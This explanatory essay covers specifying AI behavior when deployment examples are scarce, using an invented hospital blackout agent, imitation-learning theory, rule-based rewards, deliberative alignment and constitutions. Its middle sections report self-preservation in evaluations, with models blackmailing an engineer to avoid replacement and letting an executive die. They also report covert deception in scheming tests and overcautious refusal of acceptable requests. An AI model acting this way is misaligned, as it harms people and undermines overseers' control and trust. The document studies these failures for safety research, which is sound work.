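# Specifying Intended Behavior When There Are Almost No Demonstrations of the Deployment Setting

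## What it means to lack examples of a deployment setting

A language model learns from text to continue a text, answer questions and, with access to software tools, carry out tasks. Developers teach it how to behave mostly by showing it good responses or by letting it try and scoring its attempts. This works well where examples are plentiful, as with customer questions or programming exercises, but less well for a job that nobody has done in quite that form or that comes up once in ten years.

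The deployment setting is the circumstances in which people use a model: its users, its tools and permissions, the stakes, and the length of the task. A demonstration is a recorded example of the intended behavior in a given situation. Developers train the model on some demonstrations and keep others as held-out data to test it on real cases it has never seen. When almost no demonstrations exist, developers can't train or test the model well.

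Suppose a hospital network wants an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps with little human input) to allocate emergency power among its hospitals every hour during a blackout lasting days. The network has records of every choice human controllers made in three past blackouts, which lasted 4, 9 and 31 hours. These records contain 44 hourly decisions, none of them from a third day. If the developer holds out the longest blackout for testing, only 13 decisions remain for training, and the test covers a single event.

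### Where a model's behavior comes from

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence for one family of models. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model is trained to predict each next token in a dataset of up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, scientific papers and other sources. In the process, it learns about the world and about how people and machines in texts tend to act.

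Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The term has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages, usually with more specialized data than pretraining and a larger amount of data than the final stages. In work on model behavior, it usually means further training on ordinary documents, some of which a developer may have written to shape what the model does later.

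In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on pairs of prompts and responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the objective is still to predict the next token, but the text is now the kind of response the developer wants. Many developers, including the Olmo team, add a round of training on comparisons between a better response and a worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences, or a fixed rule that checks something specific, such as whether a sum is right.

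Every training stage therefore needs some input relevant to the deployment setting. Pretraining and midtraining need documents that bear on it, and supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can do without demonstrations, but it needs an environment to practice in and a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. For the blackout agent, the pretraining data includes plenty about triage and electrical engineering but almost nothing written by someone doing this particular job. The 44 decisions are available for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning would need a simulated blackout and someone to judge which of two allocations was better. If the developer provides none of this, the agent will still allocate power based on whatever it learned elsewhere.

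### Coverage gaps

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways training can leave a model unprepared. The first is a coverage gap, where the training situations don't cover the ones the model will meet. The second is an ambiguous motive, where the examples cover a situation but leave open what the model should be aiming at.

Machine-learning researchers call a situation out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the training examples. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* refines this yes-or-no label by sorting gaps in the training data by their shape. Its example is a network that learns to recognize forks after seeing ones with three and five tines. A four-tined fork is a "lake", a gap with training data on every side, and a network that has learned well should handle it. A fork with two or six tines is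 in a "bay", because its material and shape are familiar but it falls outside the training range on one important dimension, the number of tines. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table differs from the training examples in several ways at once, which puts it in the "open sea". The post puts a chatbot that ends up running the world in this last category too.

A 20-hour blackout would be a lake for the hospital agent, since the records include shorter and longer ones. A four-day blackout is at best a bay, because several dimensions leave the recorded range at once as fuel deliveries fail, staff go home exhausted, and hospitals start to move patients. The metaphor is weak here because it assumes that someone knows which dimensions matter. One can count the tines on a fork, but nobody can tell from three blackouts which features of the fourth will be new.

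### Ambiguous motives

The standard demonstration of an ambiguous motive uses the video game CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and it learned to play them well. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin on its way.

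"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same score in every training level, so the score could not distinguish between them, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They say this requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a substitute goal that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are common, so they don't consider the problem limited to one game.

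*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that ignored the coin and chose at random among moves to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. Without this comparison, the agent's score would look like partial success.

A hundred thousand levels did not help because the coin stayed in the same position while the terrain changed. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar fix, in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. This is encouraging for anyone short of data, since a few examples that distinguish the intended aim from another can help more than many that do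 not, although the developer has to think of the other aim first.

Sometimes the developer's own intention is unsettled. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that counts as an error depends on whether its trainers cared about color or shape, and the training was consistent with either.

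These were small networks trained from scratch on one game. A language model has expectations from pretraining, which may lead it to resolve an ambiguity well or badly, so the coin example shows how the failure arises but not how often to expect it. The hospital records could easily contain the same kind of ambiguity. Suppose that in all three past blackouts the largest hospital also had the most patients on ventilators. "Send power where most lives depend on it" and "send power to the largest hospital" would then both fit all 44 decisions. The two rules would conflict on the third day of a long blackout, when the large hospital has moved its intensive-care patients to a smaller one. More records like the existing ones would leave the agent just as likely to learn the wrong rule, but even one record in which a small hospital rightly came first would help a lot.

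### How mistakes compound over a long task

Scarce demonstrations hurt more as tasks grow longer. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out by how much, for a learner that copies an expert's actions. Let T be the number of steps. Let ε be the learner's average error rate per step, measured in the situations that the expert's own conduct leads to. Each step costs something between 0 and 1. If the expert's expected total cost is J(π\*) and the learner's is J(π), then

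J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + εT²

Over a whole run, the chance that the learner departs from the expert at least once is at most εT. After a departure, it may face situations that no demonstration contains, and in the worst case it gets everything wrong from there on, making at most T mistakes. Multiplying the two bounds gives εT².

With an error rate of 1% over 50 steps, the learner leaves the expert's path in up to half of all runs. Each of those runs can add a loss of up to 50, so the average extra loss can reach 25. If each mistake affected only its own step, the extra loss would be 50 × 0.01, or 0.5. The worst case occurs only if all the errors fall on the first step. If they are spread evenly and the learner never recovers, the extra loss is about 11, roughly twenty times the loss without compounding.

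Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives it as the smaller of T and εT², since the total loss over T steps can't exceed T. The hospital agent would make 96 hourly decisions in a four-day blackout. At a 1% error rate, the bound is 92 out of a maximum of 96, so it guarantees almost nothing.

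Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T if the learner has a low error rate in the situations its own actions produce, and if an expert taking over after a mistake could soon recover. Their method lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each resulting situation, and adds the answers to the training data. Records of past events seldom contain such answers. Competent controllers make few mistakes, so their logs contain few examples of recovering from one.

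Later theoretical results are more favorable. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a learner trained with logarithmic loss, the kind of objective language models use, can have a guarantee that does not worsen as the task gets longer. But that guarantee tightens with the number of complete demonstrations, so with three it rules out very little.

Language-model agents do not follow the simple arithmetic either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors at a steady rate as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. It reports that runs tend to end up either fine or badly derailed, and that researchers cannot yet predict which. The derailing is well documented. From a manual review of failed runs, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that the agent's own earlier mistakes were causing it to go wrong in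 about 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps. Stronger models surely do better, but they are also given longer tasks.

### Claude 4 and the agentic misalignment evaluation

A real coverage gap came to light in May 2025, when the AI company Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. The system card, a report on testing that accompanies the release, describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 works as an assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that a new AI system will soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Its instructions tell it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, Claude Opus 4 threatened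 to expose the affair in 84% of runs. The designers had deliberately removed other ways to avoid being replaced. When the model had such options, it strongly preferred to plead its case by email.

Anthropic developed this into the agentic misalignment evaluation, a set of fictional office scenarios in which a model can do harm to protect itself or its goal, and ran it on 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more contrived variant, most models canceled an emergency alert and let an executive die. Anthropic's researchers stressed that they had forced a choice between failure and harm, which real work seldom does. The rates show how models behave when forced to make that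 choice, but not much about how often a model in an ordinary office would do the same.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause. Most of its experiments use three scenarios of this type, staged temptations called honeypots, in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers considered three explanations: training may have accidentally rewarded the behavior, the behavior may have generalized from training in other skills, or safety training may have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned to expect in pretraining. They now think the gap is largely responsible. The great majority of Claude 4's safety data was chat without agentic tool use. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but people then began to use the model as an agent.

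Several findings support these explanations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that when the company put a smaller model through a scaled-down version of its alignment training, the misalignment rate fell slightly and soon leveled off, so more of the same data apparently would not have closed the gap. In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved markedly worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This would be expected if safety training had shaped a particular character and the model had partly stopped acting as that character. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a drama and played the AI as science fiction would portray it. Better examples and specially written documents also lowered the misalignment rate, which fits the same account.

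The evidence against the rival explanations is weaker. It comes partly from a run in which alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning, but that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is little evidence of what training in coding or other skills might have done.

Ambiguity about the intended motive may also have contributed, though Kutasov and colleagues do not frame it that way. In most of their basic safety environments, a user makes a harmful request that the model should refuse. Both "avoid doing harm" and "refuse users who ask for bad things" fit that data. No user asks for anything bad in the blackmail scenario, so only the broader aim of avoiding harm leads to the right behavior.

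Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the evaluation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) still found agents from several developers misbehaving in newly written scenarios.

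## Written rules and how they become training

Developers who cannot show a model what to do can still tell it. A model specification is a developer's written description of how its model should behave, and the simplest kind is a list of rules. For the hospital agent, someone at the network could write three in an afternoon:

- The life-support rule: send power first to the hospital where the most patients depend on powered life support.
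- The surgery rule: never cut power to an operating theater during an operation.
- The ask-first rule: when it is unclear what to do, keep the current allocation and ask the duty controller.

The 44 recorded decisions left open whether the patients or the size of the hospital mattered, and the life-support rule makes clear that the patients do. The developer still has to get the rules to the model by putting them in its prompt, using them to score its answers, or training it on its own reasoning about them.

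### Rules in the prompt

The quickest way to apply written rules is to put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task begins. The model stays the same, so the developer needs no training data, and changes to the rules take effect immediately.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models designed to work this way. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. OpenAI recommends them for harms that are new or changing, and for developers who have too few samples to train a classifier. At the hospital network, a similar model could check each proposed allocation against the three rules before the agent carried it out. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its policy-reading models, so a checker trained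 on that much data might well do better. Learning to read a policy well also took examples, since OpenAI trained the internal tool behind these models by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. Such examples need not come from the setting where a new policy applies.

Priorities are harder to convey in a prompt than single instructions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) measured how various models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. It then tested whether putting each model's own ranking in its system prompt made its choices in concrete dilemmas follow that ranking more closely. A few models improved modestly, but many, including all the Claude models, followed their rankings less closely. The paper also cites earlier work in which similar prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. The studies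 used different value sets and measures, so the numbers don't form a clean trend, and "truthfulness" is less specific than an instruction about operating theaters. Even so, I don't expect a prompt to make a model weigh a hundred rules as reliably as three.

### Rules as a score

A developer who trains the model can use the rules to grade its attempts. Mu, Helyar and colleagues did this at OpenAI for requests that a chatbot should refuse or handle with care, as described in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They had noticed that language models grade more accurately when answering small yes-or-no questions than when applying a whole policy at once, so they broke the policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and rules ranked the combinations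 of statements. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief apology with a clear refusal ranked highest, a preachy refusal lower, and a response containing the forbidden material lowest.

For a prompt p and a response c, the total reward is

R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness. Each φ is a feature of the response, usually the grader's probability that one statement about the response is true, and each w is that feature's weight. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each training prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. They adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, better responses scored at least one point higher than worse ones.

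People labeled only 518 responses, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions. According to human evaluators, the trained model avoided unsafe content 97.27% of the time and avoided refusing acceptable requests 97.01% of the time. Its F1 score, a kind of average of the two, was 97.1. A model trained on human-labeled safety data scored 91.7 because it refused about 15% of acceptable requests, though it produced no unsafe content. Much of the difference between the two scores reflects the second model's excessive caution, since a model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8.

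The method needs fewer labels, but it still needs situations to train on. Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 conversations, while the hospital network has records of 44 hours. The method also needs a capable grader. Average grader accuracy rose from 44% with the smallest model they tried to 94% with the largest. Finally, the method suits rules that are easy to judge. A grader can detect whether an allocation cuts power to an operation, but it would be less reliable on a rule about treating smaller hospitals fairly.

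### Training on reasoning about the rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of the rules. It starts with a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before answering) that has had no safety training. For each training prompt, the developer puts the relevant part of the specification in the system prompt and has the model write out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, also given the specification, filters out poor results.

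The developer then deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning still refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn to recall them. The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a scorer that has access to the specification.

OpenAI points out that earlier methods used the specification only to label training examples, and the model had to infer the rules from the labels. Deliberative alignment does not require anyone to write example answers, but it still needs prompts, so the hospital network would have to invent blackout situations for the agent to reason about.

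Other researchers have adapted the method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists SafeChain and STAR-1, two datasets of reasoning about harmful requests. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines a version in which a stronger model reads the policies and writes the reasoning, and a weaker model trains on that reasoning.

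A model that remembers a rule can apply it in an unfamiliar setting without having seen a similar example. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* offers some support for this. In its experiments, training models directly to refuse led them to rely on superficial cues, while training them on reasoning that followed written guidelines made them more robust to attacks unlike those in training.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a collaboration with the evaluation organization Apollo Research, describes a test closer to the problem of missing data. The researchers used deliberative alignment to teach two models a short specification against covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Some of its rules are for unfamiliar cases. The model should assume that something is a violation when it is unsure, and it should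 follow the rules in new situations with "no distributional exceptions".

Researchers who had not built the training tasks then used different methods to build 26 evaluations. On these, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. On conversations representative of real use, however, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two sets of results differently and does not fully understand the gap, though the trained models' greater awareness of being tested may have contributed. A developer with no data from the deployment setting would have seen only the results of the 26 evaluations.

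### Generating training data from a specification

*Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of prompts as well as answers. The system starts from OpenAI's published specification, the Model Spec, and tags each rule by topic, by the stage of an interaction it governs, and by whether it encourages or forbids something. It then draws 8 to 13 rules at a time to form a small specification and ranks them by priority.

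Several language models then take part in a contest. A planner devises a way to provoke a violation, an attacker turns the plan into a request, and a defender tries to answer within the rules. If a judge finds a violation within five rounds, SpecAlign keeps the bad answer, shows the rules to the model to be trained, and has it write a good answer. The attacker and defender swap roles after each success. Training on the resulting pairs makes good answers more likely.

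Wang and colleagues did this for ten small specifications, with 277 to 720 pairs each, at about four cents a pair. Average compliance rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. Needless refusals mostly fell, so the models had not simply become more cautious. But other language models generated the test cases and a language model scored the results, so the gains may not carry over to real users.

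The contest also depends on a defender that sometimes breaks the rules. GPT-5.2 resisted so well that it produced few usable violations, so the team chose a model from the GLM family instead. SpecAlign could generate hundreds of scenarios that tempt the hospital agent to break the surgery rule, but each would be a language model's guess at what happens in a blackout.

### Why rules suit scarce data

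A rule can cover a situation that has never happened. The network can write the surgery rule even if no operation was under way during any of the three past blackouts. Doctors and controllers can also read the rules beforehand and object to them, which they cannot do with a model's weights.

Written rules also make the model easier to audit. *SpecEval* automates the audit by extracting statements from a developer's specification, generating prompts that test them, and using models to judge the answers. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* argues that published specifications are likely to benefit the public only if there is evidence that models follow them.

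Rules are also quick to correct. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing a problem like this in human-labeled data often means relabeling or collecting more, whereas fixing a rule may take one new sentence. OpenAI often launches models with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in use, which would also be sensible for a first long blackout. Corrections are quick mainly when the rules are in a prompt or a separate checker, because a model that learned its rules through training needs more training when they change.

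### Where the blackout rules fail

Suppose it is hour 60 of a four-day blackout. Diesel for the backup generators is running out, and the agent has to decide whether a hospital should burn its fuel now or save it for the night. None of the three rules mentions fuel. The ask-first rule applies, but it requires the agent to keep the current allocation while waiting for an answer, and an allocation that suited yesterday's patients may not suit today's.

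Meanwhile, a small hospital has taken in twelve patients on ventilators and is running short of power. The only available supply feeds an operating theater at the large hospital, where an operation has two hours to go. The life-support rule requires the agent to move the power, and the surgery rule forbids it. The agent can't ask the duty controller, whose phone is dead, and leaving the power where it is would break the life-support rule.

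A fixed order of priority would remove the contradiction but could still produce the wrong result. SpecAlign's ordering places prohibitions above positive instructions that govern the same stage, so the surgery rule would take precedence and twelve patients would lose power to protect one. If the order were reversed, the agent would cut power during an operation whenever another hospital had one more patient on life support.

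The wording causes trouble even without a conflict. A ventilator with a four-hour battery may or may not count as depending on power. The same is true of a dialysis machine that a patient will need tomorrow. Two doctors could agree on every medical fact and still reach different counts.

An agent could also obey the surgery rule by telling every hospital to postpone its operations. No operation would lose power, but patients who needed urgent surgery would not get it. Mu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they first trained a model on human-labeled safety data. The model got a "perfect" safety score but refused every acceptable request in their test set. The data contained too few examples of bad refusals, and the team had to add more. The hospital network could add a rule against delaying urgent surgery, although each new rule can conflict with the others. The network could also explain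 the surgery rule's purpose, as a constitution would.

### Stress-testing a specification

A few people can check three rules by hand, but published specifications are much longer. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, searched for problems by generating situations in which two good principles conflict.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, one of three reasoning models wrote a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values. In one request, the user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also produced versions in which the user leaned towards one value or the other. After they removed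 refusals and incomplete attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained, including 300,000 that were different enough to draw different behavior from models.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0, strongly opposing the value, to 6, strongly favoring it. The researchers used these scales to score every response. For a scenario x and a group of models M, disagreement is

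D(x, M) = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across the models in M. If six models score 6 on a value and the other six score 3, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold Zhang and colleagues used for high disagreement.

They then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the specification and assessed each answer, and an answer failed if most of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed in 9.7% of the high-disagreement scenarios, compared with 0.7% of the low-disagreement ones. When five models give very different answers, one would expect at least one to be acceptable. If none is, the specification may contain incompatible requirements.

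Some cases fit that explanation. When a request could serve either research or harm, helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. Other cases depended on how the wording was interpreted, such as what counts as an objective point of view on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. Disagreement also showed where the rules lacked detail. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items for self-defense, but only some suggested safer ways to stay safe, and the judges found every answer compliant.

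The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Asked about a homeschooling curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, o3 found no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet counted the omission as a failure of accuracy. If one judge's objection is enough for an answer to fail, the headline figure rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The same ambiguity can affect training, since rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment also rely on language models to apply written policies.

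### What disagreement reveals about an unseen setting

Measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so it is useful when there is no held-out data. The hospital network could write fifty versions of hour 60, give them to a dozen models along with the three rules, and see where the answers differ. If half the models protect the operation and half protect the ventilator patients, the rules probably need work.

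Agreement among models is weaker evidence that the rules are sound. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. All the OpenAI models refused, despite the specification's instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. A dozen models trained on similar text might likewise all favor the large hospital, only because large hospitals usually have the sickest patients.

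Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* that disagreement can also arise when the rules are clear. Models differ in ability and training, and outsiders do not know which version of a specification a developer used to train a given model.

The test's main limitation is that it covers only situations that a person or model comes up with. Zhang and colleagues took their values from existing conversations, and the models they used refused to write many of the riskiest scenarios. Combining familiar values at random produces many new dilemmas, but it would not reveal, for example, that fuel becomes the main problem on the third day.

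### Checking the text for contradictions

Xie and colleagues look for conflicts in the specification itself, which a developer can do before training anything. Their tool, VeriSpec, divides the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules. It records when each rule applies, what it requires, and which examples or exceptions elsewhere in the document affect its meaning. Checking every pair would take more than 80,000 comparisons, so VeriSpec groups related rules that have the same level of authority. The Model Spec already resolves conflicts between levels by giving the higher level precedence.

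For each of the resulting 32 groups, Claude Opus 5 searches for two rules that no response could satisfy together. To report a conflict, it must describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules apply, and show that nothing in their context resolves the conflict. After five passes, VeriSpec had 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them, at a cost of $11.12 each. Without the requirement for this evidence, the same groups produced 221 candidates, of which only three were real. Giving the model the whole specification in one prompt produced 16 candidates, none of them real, often because the model missed a nearby exception.

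The confirmed conflicts involve ordinary requests. In one, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for another program to process. One rule requires a translation without comment, and another requires the assistant to point out a false premise. In another conflict, a user asks the assistant to add explanatory comments to code that contains a syntax error and return only the code. The assistant must leave the rest of the code unchanged but also return code that runs. Xie and colleagues reported all five conflicts to OpenAI, which has begun discussing them internally.

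Eight of the 13 candidates were false alarms, so people still have to review the results, and nobody knows how many conflicts the tool missed. In the hospital's rules, the tool would probably find the conflict between life support and surgery, since that situation is easy to imagine. It would not detect the missing rule about fuel, because it searches for pairs of rules that conflict, and no rule covers fuel.

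## Constitutions that give reasons

A stated reason might have made up for the hospital's missing rule about fuel. Suppose the network adds one sentence to the surgery rule, explaining that losing power during an operation can cause a patient irreversible harm. An agent that has learned this reason can use it to decide what to do when the diesel runs low, because patients on a ward without power at night can suffer the same kind of harm. The reason also counts against postponing urgent operations, which the rule alone allows.

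A constitution is a model specification that relies on principles and reasons, and developers use it to generate or judge training data. Anthropic introduced this training method in 2022 with short, mostly unexplained principles. Developers later added long explanations, and researchers have only begun to test whether they make a difference.

### Critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would explain how to get into a neighbor's wifi. They gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, then asked it to criticize each answer against a principle and rewrite it in light of the criticism. They repeated the criticism and rewriting four times per request, each time with a principle drawn at random from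 a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the requests and rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful.

In an invented example, the manager of the large hospital asks the agent on the second night of a blackout to guarantee full power until morning, so that the hospital can save its diesel. The agent drafts a reply agreeing to this. The developer then has the agent criticize the draft against the principle "prefer the allocation that risks the least irreversible harm to patients at any hospital". The agent notes that a smaller hospital has twelve patients on ventilators and almost no fuel. It rewrites the reply to guarantee power only for the large hospital's operating theater and intensive-care ward, and to ask which other wards could run on the hospital's own generators. In a second round, using a principle about honesty, it adds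 that its fuel figures are six hours old. The developer then trains the model to give the rewritten answers straight away.

In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping them made hardly any difference to the harmlessness scores. Using more principles did not raise the scores either. The model had apparently already learned what a harmless answer to a question about wifi looks like, and needed little more than a request to produce one. It may not have learned this for questions asked on the third day of a blackout, where the rewrite would depend more on the critique.

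Like rule-based rewards, the method needs situations to train on. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 requests. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a model wrote the rest by imitating examples.

### An AI judge as the source of reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a judge model picks the better one according to a principle. One of the 16 principles for this stage asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge answers A or B, and the developer records how much probability it gave to each letter. The training label for answer A is

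label(A) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75. A preference model learns from these labels to score any answer, and reinforcement learning uses the score as the reward. For the hospital manager's request, the judge might compare an answer that protects the theater and the ventilators with one that refuses to discuss it.

Bai and colleagues found that graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When they let the judge reason in writing first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, and they had to limit them to between 40% and 60% to keep the trained model from giving extreme responses. The judge replaced people only in labeling harm, and they still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

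Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it almost never gave evasive answers. Part of its advantage came from the test, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer a thoughtful objection to a canned refusal, while the older human labels had rewarded canned refusals.

The method works for whatever the developer writes down. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version and used it to train eleven characters, including a loving assistant and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful advice. They used constitutions of about ten first-person statements. A teacher model answered prompts with the constitution in view, the model in training answered without it, and training favored the teacher's answers. The model then trained on 10,000 reflections it had written about its own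 character and 2,000 conversations it had held with itself. Afterwards, three small models from different companies ranked about 150 character traits much more similarly, with the average correlation between their rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI now write

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic argues for cultivating judgment over laying down rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to get around. But nobody can write rules for every situation, and Anthropic worries that a model may learn unintended lessons from following a rule where it serves no purpose. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. A model that follows this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person might come to see itself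 as caring more about protecting itself than about the person. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and explains its reasons for most of its other guidance.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) state a testable version of the hypothesis behind this approach. A model that understands why a rule exists should be able to work out what to do in a new situation, where a model that knows only the rule will struggle. The rival hypothesis is that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar settings, and that more detailed rules would leave fewer gaps.

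OpenAI has moved towards relying on models' judgment while keeping more of the structure of a rulebook. In October 2026 it reorganized its Model Spec around five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, help people make their own choices, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made this change because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and minimizing harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries. Developers direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the boundaries set by OpenAI and the developers.

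Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same "red lines". In the October 2025 version, these ruled out any use of OpenAI's models for critical and high-severity harms such as acts of violence (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz still reads the document as a set of principles for action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the difference has grown.

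A passage in the new Spec applies directly to hour 60. Following instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, but a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them, so OpenAI's solution is for the model to point out what the person may have overlooked and leave the choice to them. If the duty controller orders the agent to keep the current allocation, the agent should mention the twelve ventilators and then accept the controller's answer. This is sensible advice as long as the agent can reach the controller.

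Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. This matters for a developer without demonstrations, because the worked examples in the constitution may be the only ones the model gets. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them on it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

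### Comparing rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues tested the two hypotheses by writing three specifications around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second also explained the values and motives behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second, so any advantage of the explanations could not come from length alone. In the hospital's case, the second would explain why interrupting an operation is dangerous, while the third would specify when an operation begins, whether a biopsy counts, and what to do if the surgeon has not yet made an incision.

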